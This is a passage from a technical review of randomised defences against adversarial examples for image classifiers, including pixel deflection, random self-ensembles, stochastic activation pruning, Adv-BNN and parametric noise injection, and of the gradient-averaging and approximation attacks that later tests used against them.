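The attacker transforms the current image x̂, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to x̂ as if the transformation had not happened. This approximation makes individual steps slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. When the researchers also used the approximation in the forward pass, in place of the real defence, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

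The two methods can be combined against a defence that is both random and non-differentiable. The attacker draws k random versions of the transformation, computes the approximate gradient for each and averages the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this combination on total variance minimisation and quilting, and EOT alone on cropping. They reproduced Guo and colleagues' finding that the strongest of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy against existing attacks at the smallest budget. Their attack reduced that accuracy to 0%, and every targeted attempt succeeded.

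That budget was a normalised l2 distance of 0.01, meaning the perturbation's length was 1% of the image's. The paper's text also gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, but its summary of results gives 0.005. Only 0.005 can be right, because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation 1% as long as the image has a root-mean-square of at most 0.01.

### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, also deliberately chose an operation without a derivative, because attackers had got past earlier defences by differentiating through them. Their method replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another from a small window around it, and repeats this 100 times. It favours pixels outside the main object, which it locates from the network's activity. A wavelet filter then smooths the image by shrinking fine detail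 that looks like noise.

A hundred pixels is about 0.1% of a 299-by-299 image. The defence was tested on images that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly to begin with. Using the majority vote of ten runs, the defended network's accuracy was 98.9% without an attack and between 81.5% and 98.0% against six attacks with small perturbations. The attacker had the network's weights but made the adversarial images without the defence in place. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD, arguing that it does not scale well to large images.

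Their comparison of the separate parts also shows how fragile some of these adversarial images were. Against Carlini-Wagner, the wavelet filter alone, which involves no randomness, gave 95.4% accuracy, the same as random deflection alone. Deflection did much better than the filter against FGSM, with 79.7% accuracy compared with 40.6% for the filter.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the defence's original implementation with PGD, using BPDA for the step that replaces pixels. With an l-infinity budget of 4 levels out of 255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant the classifier returned the chosen wrong label on at least nine draws out of ten.

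Their short note does not mention averaging over draws, which may not have been needed for this defence. The random step leaves 99.9% of the pixels unchanged, so the identity function approximates it very closely, and the gradient probably varies little from one draw to the next.

### Disagreement over what the attacker may know

Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is "not useful". In earlier work, they had defined this attacker solely to show that some defences failed even against a very weak opponent. They argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know the method but not its exact parameters.

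The objection applies differently to the three defences. Xie and colleagues claimed protection against an attacker who knows everything, including the layers, except the random values drawn. The EOT attack assumed no more knowledge than that, so it directly contradicts their claim. Guo and colleagues measured their defence against an attacker who did not know about the transformation, and a stronger attack by someone who does know does not contradict those results. But they also wrote that a non-differentiable, random transformation makes attacks difficult even when the attacker knows both the network and the transformation, and the 2018 attack contradicts that. They had left attacks designed against their own defences for future work. Prakash and colleagues described their attacks as white-box because the attacker sees the weights, which is a looser definition than Athalye and Carlini's.

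Guo and colleagues replied in private correspondence, reported in a footnote by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, that the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not have complete information about the quilting process. This is a fair point, but that protection would come from secrecy rather than the randomness Guo and colleagues' paper argued for. A hidden patch library is a fixed secret, like hidden network weights, and would protect a classifier in the same way even if the patches were not chosen at random.

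The attackers tried to make their implementations fair. In slides for a conference talk, Carlini (2018) reported that they had reproduced the original results against the original, weaker attacks and shown their findings to the defences' authors. He acknowledged that they might still have made mistakes and pointed to their public code.

In March 2018, Xie and colleagues built random resizing and padding into an attack of their own, to make adversarial examples transfer better to networks the attacker can't see rather than to answer the EOT result. They reported that, compared with ordinary iterative attacks, theirs succeeded much more often against unseen networks and about as often against the network it attacked directly.

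## How does a random self-ensemble work, and how did it do in its authors' tests?

Unlike random resizing and padding, which changes only the image, Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble (RSE) adds noise at many points inside the classifier network. It trains the network to work with this noise, then labels each image by averaging several noisy predictions. The name comes from treating a single network under many draws of noise as an ensemble of networks.

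### The algorithm

A noise layer adds a random number to every value that reaches it. Each number is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Liu and colleagues put one noise layer in front of every convolution layer. VGG-16, one of the networks they tested, has 13 convolution layers, so an image passes through 13 noise layers. The first adds noise to the pixels, and the rest add it to the network's internal values. The noise accumulates because each layer works on the noisy output of the layer before it, as *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes.

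Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a training image and its label.
2. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer.
3. Run the network with the noise in place, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss.

To classify a new image, the network again draws fresh noise for every layer and computes a probability for each class. It does this n times, adds up the probabilities and returns the class with the highest total:

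$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\epsilon_j}(w, x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, p_k.$$

Here f is the network, w its weights, and ε_j the complete set of noise values in draw j.

Adding probabilities can give a different answer from a majority vote, because draws with more confident predictions count for more. Suppose three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "dog" gets the remainder each time. Dog wins two of the three draws, but cat has the higher total, 1.7 against 1.3.

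For VGG-16, Liu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 inside the network, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and averaged 50 draws. Accuracy on clean images levelled off at about 10 draws, and sooner with less noise, so they recommend 10 where running time matters. RSE saves mostly on storage, because it stores one network however many draws it averages, while a hundred copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, would take up 24 gigabytes. It doesn't save computation in the same way, because each draw requires another full run of the network.

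### Why train on single draws and then average?

RSE trains on one draw at a time but classifies with an average over many, and good training on the first need not produce good results on the second. Liu and colleagues' first piece of mathematics connects the two. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The negative logarithm is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and for any such function Jensen's inequality puts the average of the outputs at or above the output of the average. Writing p_ε(y) for the probability of the true class y under noise ε,

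$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[-\log p_\epsilon(y)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[p_\epsilon(y)\big].$$

Training lowers the left side. The right side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and it can never be larger.

If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 under half of its draws and 0.3 under the other half, the two losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The average probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511. The difference comes entirely from disagreement between draws. If every draw gave 0.6, the average loss and the loss of the average probability would both be 0.511.

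The bound guarantees a correct label when the training loss is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because the averaged prediction then gives the true class a probability above one half. The training loss in the example is 0.655, so the averaged prediction is correct, even though half of the single draws give the true class a probability of only 0.3.

Liu and colleagues credit the idea to *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017), which used the same inequality to study training with several noise samples per image. It showed that each extra sample makes the bound tighter, or at least no looser. The same reasoning explains why a few draws are enough at test time. In the example, the expected loss is 0.655 with one draw, 0.583 with two and 0.524 with ten, so ten draws achieve about nine tenths of the drop from 0.655 to 0.511.

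After the useful step from Jensen's inequality, their derivation takes another that adds little. It replaces the true class with whichever class has the highest average probability, which can only lower the loss again. But a small final value shows only that the network is confident. If the network gives 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the right one, the final value is 0.223, which is low even though the answer is wrong.

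The argument also leaves out the attacker. Jensen's inequality holds for adversarial images as well as clean ones, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual draws. Training, though, lowers that average loss only on clean images. The derivation therefore explains why RSE stays accurate on clean images despite its noise, but it does not show whether RSE resists attack.

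### Does the noise make the loss less sensitive?

The second derivation is meant to explain the robustness. Treat the loss on one image as a function ℓ of all the noise values together. For small noise, a Taylor expansion around zero gives

$$\ell(\epsilon) \approx \ell(0) + \epsilon^{\top}\nabla \ell(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} H \epsilon,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears, because positive and negative noise values are equally likely. In the last term, the product of two different noise values averages to zero, and the square of any one value averages to σ². What remains is

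$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\ell(\epsilon)\big] \approx \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along each noise value, so training with noise resembles training without noise but with a penalty on total curvature. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues used the squared size of the whole matrix instead of the trace; the conference version corrects this.

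Liu and colleagues go further and call the penalty "Lipschitz regularization". A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

$$|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. It is a limit on slope, and a small one would indeed help, since a small change to the image could then change the loss only slightly. Getting from the trace to the Lipschitz constant takes three assumptions, and none of them is safe.

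The noise has to be small, but a standard deviation of 0.2 is 51 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise added to its pixels has a typical l2 length of about 11. In Liu and colleagues' tests, changes averaging 0.21 in length fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time. Changes in random directions are much less harmful than changes in chosen ones, but a loss that can change so much over a distance of 0.21 may not follow a simple quadratic curve out to 11.

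The loss also has to be convex in the noise. Liu and colleagues state this as a simplifying assumption, but it generally doesn't hold in a deep network. Without convexity, upward curvature in one direction can cancel downward curvature in another, so the trace can be zero even when the loss is strongly curved, as with the function a² − b². Even with convexity, their inequalities only place the trace between the largest entry of H and d times that entry, where d is the number of noise values. For a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images, d is around 185,000.

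The last assumption, that curvature can substitute for slope, fails when the loss rises in a straight line. Such a loss has no curvature however steep it is, so the penalty does not apply to it, even though it would be ideal for an attacker.

Adversarial training treats the slope quite differently. In a follow-up paper on networks with random weights, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, expand the loss of adversarial training in the same way and get, to first order,

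$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell(x) \rVert,$$

where γ is the perturbation budget. The slope term survives because an attacker always pushes in the harmful direction. Random noise pushes in the harmful direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half.

The derivation still gives some reason to expect robustness, though much less than an equivalence with Lipschitz regularisation would. For a two-class classifier with a linear score, weights w and the usual logarithmic loss, the trace of the Hessian with respect to the input is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the true class. The penalty therefore discourages large weights, which make the score steep. With ‖w‖ = 10 and σ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.02 when p is 0.99, so noise training would flatten the classifier mainly around images it is unsure of.

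### Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack

Liu and colleagues tested RSE on CIFAR-10 with two networks, VGG-16 and the more recent ResNeXt, and on STL-10 with a small network they call Model A. STL-10 has larger images, 96 by 96 pixels, but only 5,000 of them for training. They used the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack and compared RSE with three other defences:

- **Defensive distillation** trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first.
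- **FGSM adversarial training** mixes clean images with one-step adversarial examples.
- **Bounded activations**, a method from Zantedeschi and colleagues, caps the values that the network's units can produce and adds slight Gaussian noise to the training images.

The results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 are below. The number above each column is c, the weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. The undefended network scores about 92% without an attack.

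| Defence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| Bounded activations | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

RSE leads by a wide margin in every column, but two of its rivals were weak choices. Liu and colleagues themselves cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation does not work against this attack. The FGSM training used budgets between 0.1 and 0.3, or roughly 26 to 77 levels out of 255, far above the 8 levels common in tests on CIFAR-10. The resulting network did no better than one without a defence. The only serious competitor in the table, bounded activations, also relies on noise, though only during training.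 It helped on ResNeXt but did worse than no defence on STL-10, whereas RSE helped on all three combinations of network and dataset.

The columns are hard to interpret as robust accuracy because a fixed c doesn't set a perturbation budget. With a confidence margin of zero, the attack's loss is c times the true class's lead in score if the image is unchanged, and ‖r‖² if a change r fools the classifier. If fooling the classifier takes a change longer than the square root of c times the original lead, leaving the image unchanged gives a lower loss. For an original lead of 10, that limit is about 0.32 when c is 0.01 and about 1.41 when c is 0.2. This is also why the undefended network still gets 30% right in the first column.

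The limit depends on the scale of the classifier's scores as well as on c. Halving all the scores of the network with bounded activations would leave every image's label unchanged, and every adversarial example would still work. But it would have the same effect on the attack as halving c, so the network's accuracy in the c = 0.06 column would rise from 30.94% to 47.93%. Training with noise may well make a network's scores less extreme, and part of RSE's lead could come from that, though we can't tell from the table how much.

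Liu and colleagues also plotted the average size of the changes, which allows a better comparison. At an average distortion of 0.21, the attack fooled the undefended VGG-16 more than 99% of the time and the RSE version about 20% of the time. The scale of the scores can't easily account for such a large difference. The changes are small, though: a distortion of 0.21, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one level. An attack with an l-infinity budget of 8 levels could make a distortion about eight times as large.

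They illustrate targeted attacks with a single photograph of a ship, which the attack tried to get classified as each of the nine other classes. For six of the nine, the attack needed more distortion against RSE than against any other defence. The average over the nine was 15.8 for RSE, compared with 3.4 without a defence, but for "horse" the two were almost equal, at 9.45 and 9.22. One photograph can't support a general claim. The unit is also unclear, since these figures are many times larger than the distortions reported for the untargeted attacks.

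### Which parts of RSE matter?

Liu and colleagues tested whether RSE needs noise in both training and testing by removing the noise from each stage in turn, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. With noise only at test time, the network classified about 20% of unattacked images correctly, even after averaging its predictions, because an ordinary network can't tolerate this much noise unless it has trained with it. With noise only in training, the network did worse than full RSE under weak attacks.

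That second comparison is more interesting because a network with noise only in training gives the attacker a network that doesn't change. Full RSE also adds noise at test time, which makes the gradient vary between runs, and it averages predictions over many noise draws. Either difference could explain its better score. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with the same 50 noise draws fixed in advance, which would have kept the averaging but removed the randomness.

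They varied the amount of noise, from none up to 0.2 at the input and 0.1 inside the network. More noise raised accuracy under stronger attacks but lowered it under the weakest ones, where c is about 0.01 or less. For ResNeXt they chose 0.1 in both places.

Averaging helped against weaker attacks but hurt against strong ones. With c below 0.4, the 50-draw version scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single draw. With c above 1, where the average distortion exceeds 0.93, it scored lower. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a strong attack fools most draws, so the averaged prediction is wrong, while a single draw can still be right by chance.

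A simplified calculation supports them. Suppose the classifier takes a majority vote of 11 draws, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the vote is right 92% of the time, but if it is 30%, the vote is right only 8% of the time. RSE sums probabilities instead of counting votes, but the effect should be similar. Xie and colleagues saw a related pattern when they averaged over random resizing and padding. In both cases, averaging makes the classifier more likely to return its usual answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

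### The comparison with PGD adversarial training

The table omits the strongest rival, Mądry and colleagues' PGD adversarial training. The conference version of the paper adds a comparison with it, with PGD training given a budget of 8 levels. Liu and colleagues plotted the accuracy of both methods for l-infinity distortions from 0 to 0.05, or about 13 levels. They describe PGD training as "only slightly better" than RSE and say its main weakness is that it takes about ten times longer to train.

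This is the fairest of their tests, since PGD training is a strong defence and both methods are tested under the same limits on distortion. Its result also contradicts the paper's claims that RSE significantly outperforms existing defences in all the experiments and that Mądry and colleagues' approach does not work very well on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Coming close to PGD training in a tenth of the training time would still be an achievement. But RSE loses some of that saving in use, because it needs 10 to 50 runs per image where an adversarially trained network needs one. For a model that classifies millions of images, the extra runs could easily outweigh the shorter training. The comparison also depends on how well the attack on RSE handled its noise, which the adversarially trained network doesn't have.

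### How the attack dealt with the noise

In the conference version, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the randomisation procedure, which is right for a white-box test, and say that the Carlini-Wagner objective "will change accordingly". They put the new objective and an experiment on a much larger dataset in an appendix, so the main text gives no formula, no number of draws per step and no results beyond CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

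Liu and colleagues cite Athalye and Carlini's 2018 note for the change of objective and describe it as a proposal for attacking an ensemble. The note contains no such proposal. It tests pixel deflection and a second defence, which cleans images with a neural network and involves no randomness. The citation may have the wrong number, because the next entry in the reference list is a paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that describes averaging gradients over draws.

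*ADV-BNN*, which shares two of its authors with the RSE paper, gives a fuller account of how to attack a random network. Liu, Li and colleagues look for one change ξ that raises the expected loss over the noise. They draw new noise at every step and follow the gradient for that draw:

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t + \eta_t \, \nabla_{\xi}\, \ell\big(f(x + \xi_t;\, w, \epsilon_t),\, y\big).$$

Here η_t is the step size. This is expectation over transformation with one draw per step, and it relies on many small steps to average out the noise. They say that iterative attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and PGD already do this when run against a network that draws new noise each time.

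Whether single draws work depends on how the attack uses each gradient. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the steps cancelled because the attack kept only the signs of the gradients, as l-infinity PGD does. The whole gradients, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), add up to (2, 2), which moves both pixels in the right direction. Single draws are therefore more likely to weaken a PGD test of RSE than a Carlini-Wagner test, provided the Carlini-Wagner attack takes enough steps.

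The Carlini-Wagner attack has a different weakness here. When its confidence margin κ is zero, it produces images so close to the decision boundary that averaging over 50 draws may give the correct label. Liu and colleagues do not report the value of κ they used.

The two versions of the paper also leave some doubt about which experiment produced the main table. Liu and colleagues' earlier version doesn't mention adapting the attack, and it gives the input noise for VGG-16 as 0.4, twice the later figure. Yet all 25 accuracies in the table are the same in both versions, to two decimal places. Neither version explains the change, but both differences could have harmless causes. The original attack may already have drawn new noise at every step, as *ADV-BNN* describes, in which case the later version only added a description of what the code already did. The two noise figures could also describe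 the same noise on different scales, because a standard deviation of 0.4 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1 equals 0.2 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, although the earlier version also gives its scale as 0 to 1.

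## How has noise inside the network fared against stronger attacks?

Random self-ensemble (RSE) trains a network to work with noise, whereas stochastic activation pruning (SAP) adds randomness to a network that is already trained and needs no further training. SAP switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network runs. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, where they treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the best strategy for both sides is generally to choose at random.

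### How stochastic activation pruning works

In each layer, SAP picks a neuron r times, and it can pick the same one more than once. The chance of picking neuron j is proportional to the size of its output h_j. Each pick has probability p_j, and the neuron survives if SAP picks it at least once, which has probability q_j:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^{r}.$$

SAP sets the neurons it doesn't sample to zero and divides each remaining neuron's output by q_j, its probability of being kept, so that its average output over many runs stays at its original value, h_j. Dhillon and colleagues suggested setting r, the number of samples drawn, to the number of neurons in the layer.

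If a layer has three neurons with outputs of 6, 3 and 1, and r is 3, the neurons survive 94%, 66% and 27% of the time. The strongest signals nearly always get through, which limits the loss of accuracy on clean images. When the smallest one survives, SAP scales its output up from 1 to about 3.7.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP only with single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues objected that such an attack uses the gradient from just one random draw. Their own attack took many steps and averaged 10 gradients at each step. They also had to fix the gradient calculation, which produced enormous values because it divided by numbers very close to zero (presumably the q_j of neurons with tiny outputs). They reported that SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with an l-infinity budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031.

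### A correction to the attack

Both figures came from a weakened version of SAP. Dhillon and Carlini, who each co-wrote one of the papers, explained the mistake in a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). SAP averages its predictions over several runs, but Carlini left this out when he rebuilt it for the 2018 tests. Without averaging, he had to double r to reach the reported clean accuracy of about 83%. In the three-neuron example, doubling r raises the smallest neuron's chance of survival from 27% to 47%, so the layer behaves less randomly.

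With r at its recommended value and predictions averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time with a perturbation budget of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps.

But adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning produced the chosen label 70% of the time when SAP classified them. An attack that ignores a defence should not beat one that takes it into account, so this suggested that SAP was hiding its gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeping the pruning when they ran the network but leaving it out when they computed the gradients. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% with a budget of 0.031.

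SAP therefore fails, but averaging ten gradients was not enough to show it. The average over all draws is still the right gradient to follow, but the corrected version drops more neurons, so its gradients probably vary more between draws, and ten may be too few to estimate the average. Dhillon and Carlini don't report trying more. Their successful attack avoided the problem by using the original network's gradients, which are a good guide because SAP leaves the weights unchanged. They warn that BPDA often makes attacks worse unless it is applied carefully.

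### What changes when the network trains with noise

None of this shows that RSE fails. Athalye and colleagues did not include RSE among the nine defences they studied, and unlike SAP, its weights adapt to the noise during training.

This adaptation lets a network tolerate far more noise. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), test-time noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 reduced a network trained without noise to guessing. Training with noise allowed the level to rise to 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Such training may also make the network less sensitive to small changes. An attacker who switches off the noise in RSE still faces a network that differs from an ordinarily trained one, whereas switching off SAP restores the original network.

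Liu and colleagues' main results for RSE can't be compared directly with tests at a fixed budget, because the constant c in the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the change. The attack can also change a few pixels by much more than the 8 levels out of 255 that an l-infinity budget of that size allows.

### Tests of RSE at a fixed budget

Three later papers each proposed a new randomised defence and compared it on CIFAR-10 with RSE, or with noise like RSE's: *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues), *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The first two rows of the table give robust accuracy, and the last gives the share of targeted attacks that failed. That standard is easier for the defence to meet, because an attack also counts as failed when the image gets a wrong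 label other than the target.

| Test | Budget | PGD steps | Draws per step | RSE or similar noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and colleagues | 0.035 | 20 | 1 | about 31% | 31.1% |
| Rakin and colleagues | 0.031 | 7 | 1 | 40% | 46.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.031 | 100 | 1 or 10 | 0% | 56.6% |

The 31% figure for RSE is an estimate, because Liu, Li and colleagues plotted RSE's accuracy without stating it. They do report in their abstract that their new method is 14 percentage points ahead of both RSE and adversarial training. Two of them had also worked on RSE, so this is not an independent test, though in this paper they were arguing for its successor.

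Rakin and colleagues compared RSE on a ResNeXt with adversarial training on a widened 20-layer ResNet. They don't say whether they ran RSE themselves. The networks differed, but their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 87.5% and 87%. The attack ran for only seven steps, so a longer one might have lowered both networks' accuracy under attack.

The 0% in the last row is less decisive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues tested much weaker noise than Liu and colleagues had recommended. At the recommended level, their small network's clean accuracy fell to 60%, so they cut the noise to a tenth, with standard deviations of 0.02 at the input and 0.01 inside the network. They also don't mention averaging predictions over several draws, which is one of the two parts of RSE. Against noise this weak, computing gradients with the noise switched off worked about as well as averaging them over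 ten draws.

They also compared stronger noise with adversarial training by dividing the gain in attacks resisted by the loss in clean accuracy. Under PGD, noise gained about 6.2 percentage points in attacks resisted for each point of clean accuracy lost, while adversarial training gained 7.4. This fits the other two papers, in which RSE performed as well as adversarial training or somewhat worse.

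None of the three papers reports an attack that averages gradients over several noise draws per step against RSE at its recommended noise level. The 31% and 40% are therefore best read as upper limits on RSE's robust accuracy.

### Switching between separately trained parts

Wang and colleagues' own defence, hierarchical random switching (HRS), chooses between sets of weights instead of adding noise. It divides a network into blocks and keeps several versions of each block, with the same structure but different weights. For each image, it picks one version of each block at random, so two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks.

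The researchers trained the versions of the first block separately, from different random starting weights, and froze them. They trained the versions of the second block while the first block switched at random, so that each would work with any version of the first. Clean accuracy fell only from 79.17% to 78.69% because every combination is a working network. With a budget of 8 levels, PGD produced the chosen label on 51.1% of images, and a version using the Carlini-Wagner loss did so on 54.5%. Averaging gradients over ten draws helped the attacker only slightly.

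HRS would plausibly be harder to attack than weak noise, because separately trained networks have different weaknesses. However, Wang and colleagues give the attack's step size as a strangely large 0.1, over three times the budget of 0.031. If both are on the same pixel scale, every step pushes each pixel to one edge of the budget. The final image then depends only on the signs of the last gradient, which makes the attack little better than FGSM. A fairer test would use smaller steps and more draws. With only 900 networks, an attacker could also compute the exact average gradient.

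### Adv-BNN

Noise and adversarial training can also work together. Liu, Li and colleagues' method, Adv-BNN, puts the noise in the weights, following an approach called a Bayesian neural network. Instead of a single value, each weight has a mean μ and a spread e^s, both of which the network learns. Every run draws new weights:

$$w = \mu + e^{s}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

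Each training step uses PGD to make adversarial examples while the weights vary at random. It then draws new weights, classifies those examples with them, and adjusts μ and s to lower the loss.

Training might be expected to shrink the noise to nothing, since noise makes classification harder. Adv-BNN prevents this with a penalty for moving away from a fixed Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s₀. For a weight with spread σ = e^s, the penalty is

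$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The first term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the noise can't disappear.

On CIFAR-10, under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN had an accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training alone. Their clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 79.7% and 80.3% respectively. Random weights gave no protection without adversarial training.

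The attack drew the noise only once per step, and such an attack can stall when PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, as in the two-pixel example. Liu, Li and colleagues found that even 1,000 steps barely lowered accuracy, but more steps don't help if they cancel out.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test with gradients averaged over several draws at each step. He used the published models but covered only STL-10, because the released code for the other datasets had problems. He also retuned adversarial training to get a stronger baseline. The table adds Liu, Li and colleagues' original baseline to his results. It gives figures for attacks using single-draw and averaged gradients, which are identical for a network without noise.

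| Network | Clean | 0.035, single | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, single | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | same | 7.0% | same |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Averaging gradients removed Adv-BNN's lead over the retuned baseline, but the two are not directly comparable because retuning had lowered that baseline's clean accuracy by more than nine points. With averaged gradients, Adv-BNN falls between the two baselines on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at both attack budgets. We would expect this if the noise only moved the network along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

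When trained on the stronger attack, Adv-BNN did slightly better than the retuned baseline at both budgets. Zimmermann cautions that this advantage may be due to the choice of training settings.

### Parametric noise injection

Rakin and colleagues' method, parametric noise injection (PNI), learns how much noise to add to each layer. By default it adds noise to the weights:

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

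Here v is a weight, σ is the standard deviation of the weights in its layer, and α is a learned number shared by the whole layer. Half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from adversarial ones.

PNI relies on adversarial training to keep the noise from disappearing, whereas Adv-BNN uses a penalty. When the researchers trained on clean images only, every α shrank below 0.01 and accuracy under PGD was 0%. With adversarial training, α grew as high as 0.77 in the early layers but stayed close to zero in most of the later ones.

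Their tests used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 levels and seven-step PGD. They also ran the same trained networks with the noise switched off, which helps to show where the gain comes from. These are the results for two sizes of network:

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-20, four times wider | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

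PNI beat adversarial training on both networks with its noise on, but did worse with it off. The same was true of five of the other networks tested, except that the 56-layer ResNet stayed slightly ahead even without noise. So the gain comes almost entirely from noise at test time, rather than from any lasting improvement that noise makes to the weights. This counts against Rakin and colleagues' view that PNI works by regularising the network during training.

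Noise at test time can make the classifier more robust or make the attack less effective, and these results don't separate the two. Rakin and colleagues argued that the attack was working properly. PNI showed none of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and its accuracy levelled off after about 40 PGD steps. If single-draw gradients were the problem, Rakin and colleagues expected a longer attack to break the defence. But this argument has the same weakness as the 1,000-step test of Adv-BNN. They did not report an attack that averaged over draws of the noise.

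In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) retrained PNI on an 18-layer ResNet and attacked it with the same budget. Their method averages over both the network's noise and nearby images. At each step, it makes 16 copies of the current image, adds slight Gaussian noise to each, and computes 16 gradients per copy with different draws of the network's noise. It then follows the average of all 256 gradients. Averaging over nearby images smooths out small bumps in the loss that could otherwise send the attack in the wrong direction.

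Ordinary PGD with ten steps left PNI with 50.6% accuracy. Averaging gradients over the network's noise alone lowered this only to 49.1%, and averaging over nearby images alone lowered it to 48.7%, but doing both lowered it to 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of averaging solve different problems. However, some of the difference could come from the number of gradients, because the combined attack used 256 per step and each kind of averaging alone used 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried up to 32 draws of one kind without matching the combination, but that is still far fewer than 256.

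Attacks with 100 steps reduced PNI's accuracy further, to 31.4% under ordinary PGD and 13.7% under the combined attack. The 31.4% figure conflicts with Rakin and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off after about 40 steps. The 13.7% figure is far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone at the same budget, although they used a different network. The low accuracy under the combined attack may partly reflect how well this copy of PNI was trained, because a larger PNI network kept 31.3% accuracy under the same attack on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset.

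## Does randomness help when the attacker cannot see the model?

The attacks on defences that add noise inside the network all used the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can't compute the classifier's gradients or average them over random draws, and has to rely on adversarial examples transferred from another model or on queries to the classifier.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

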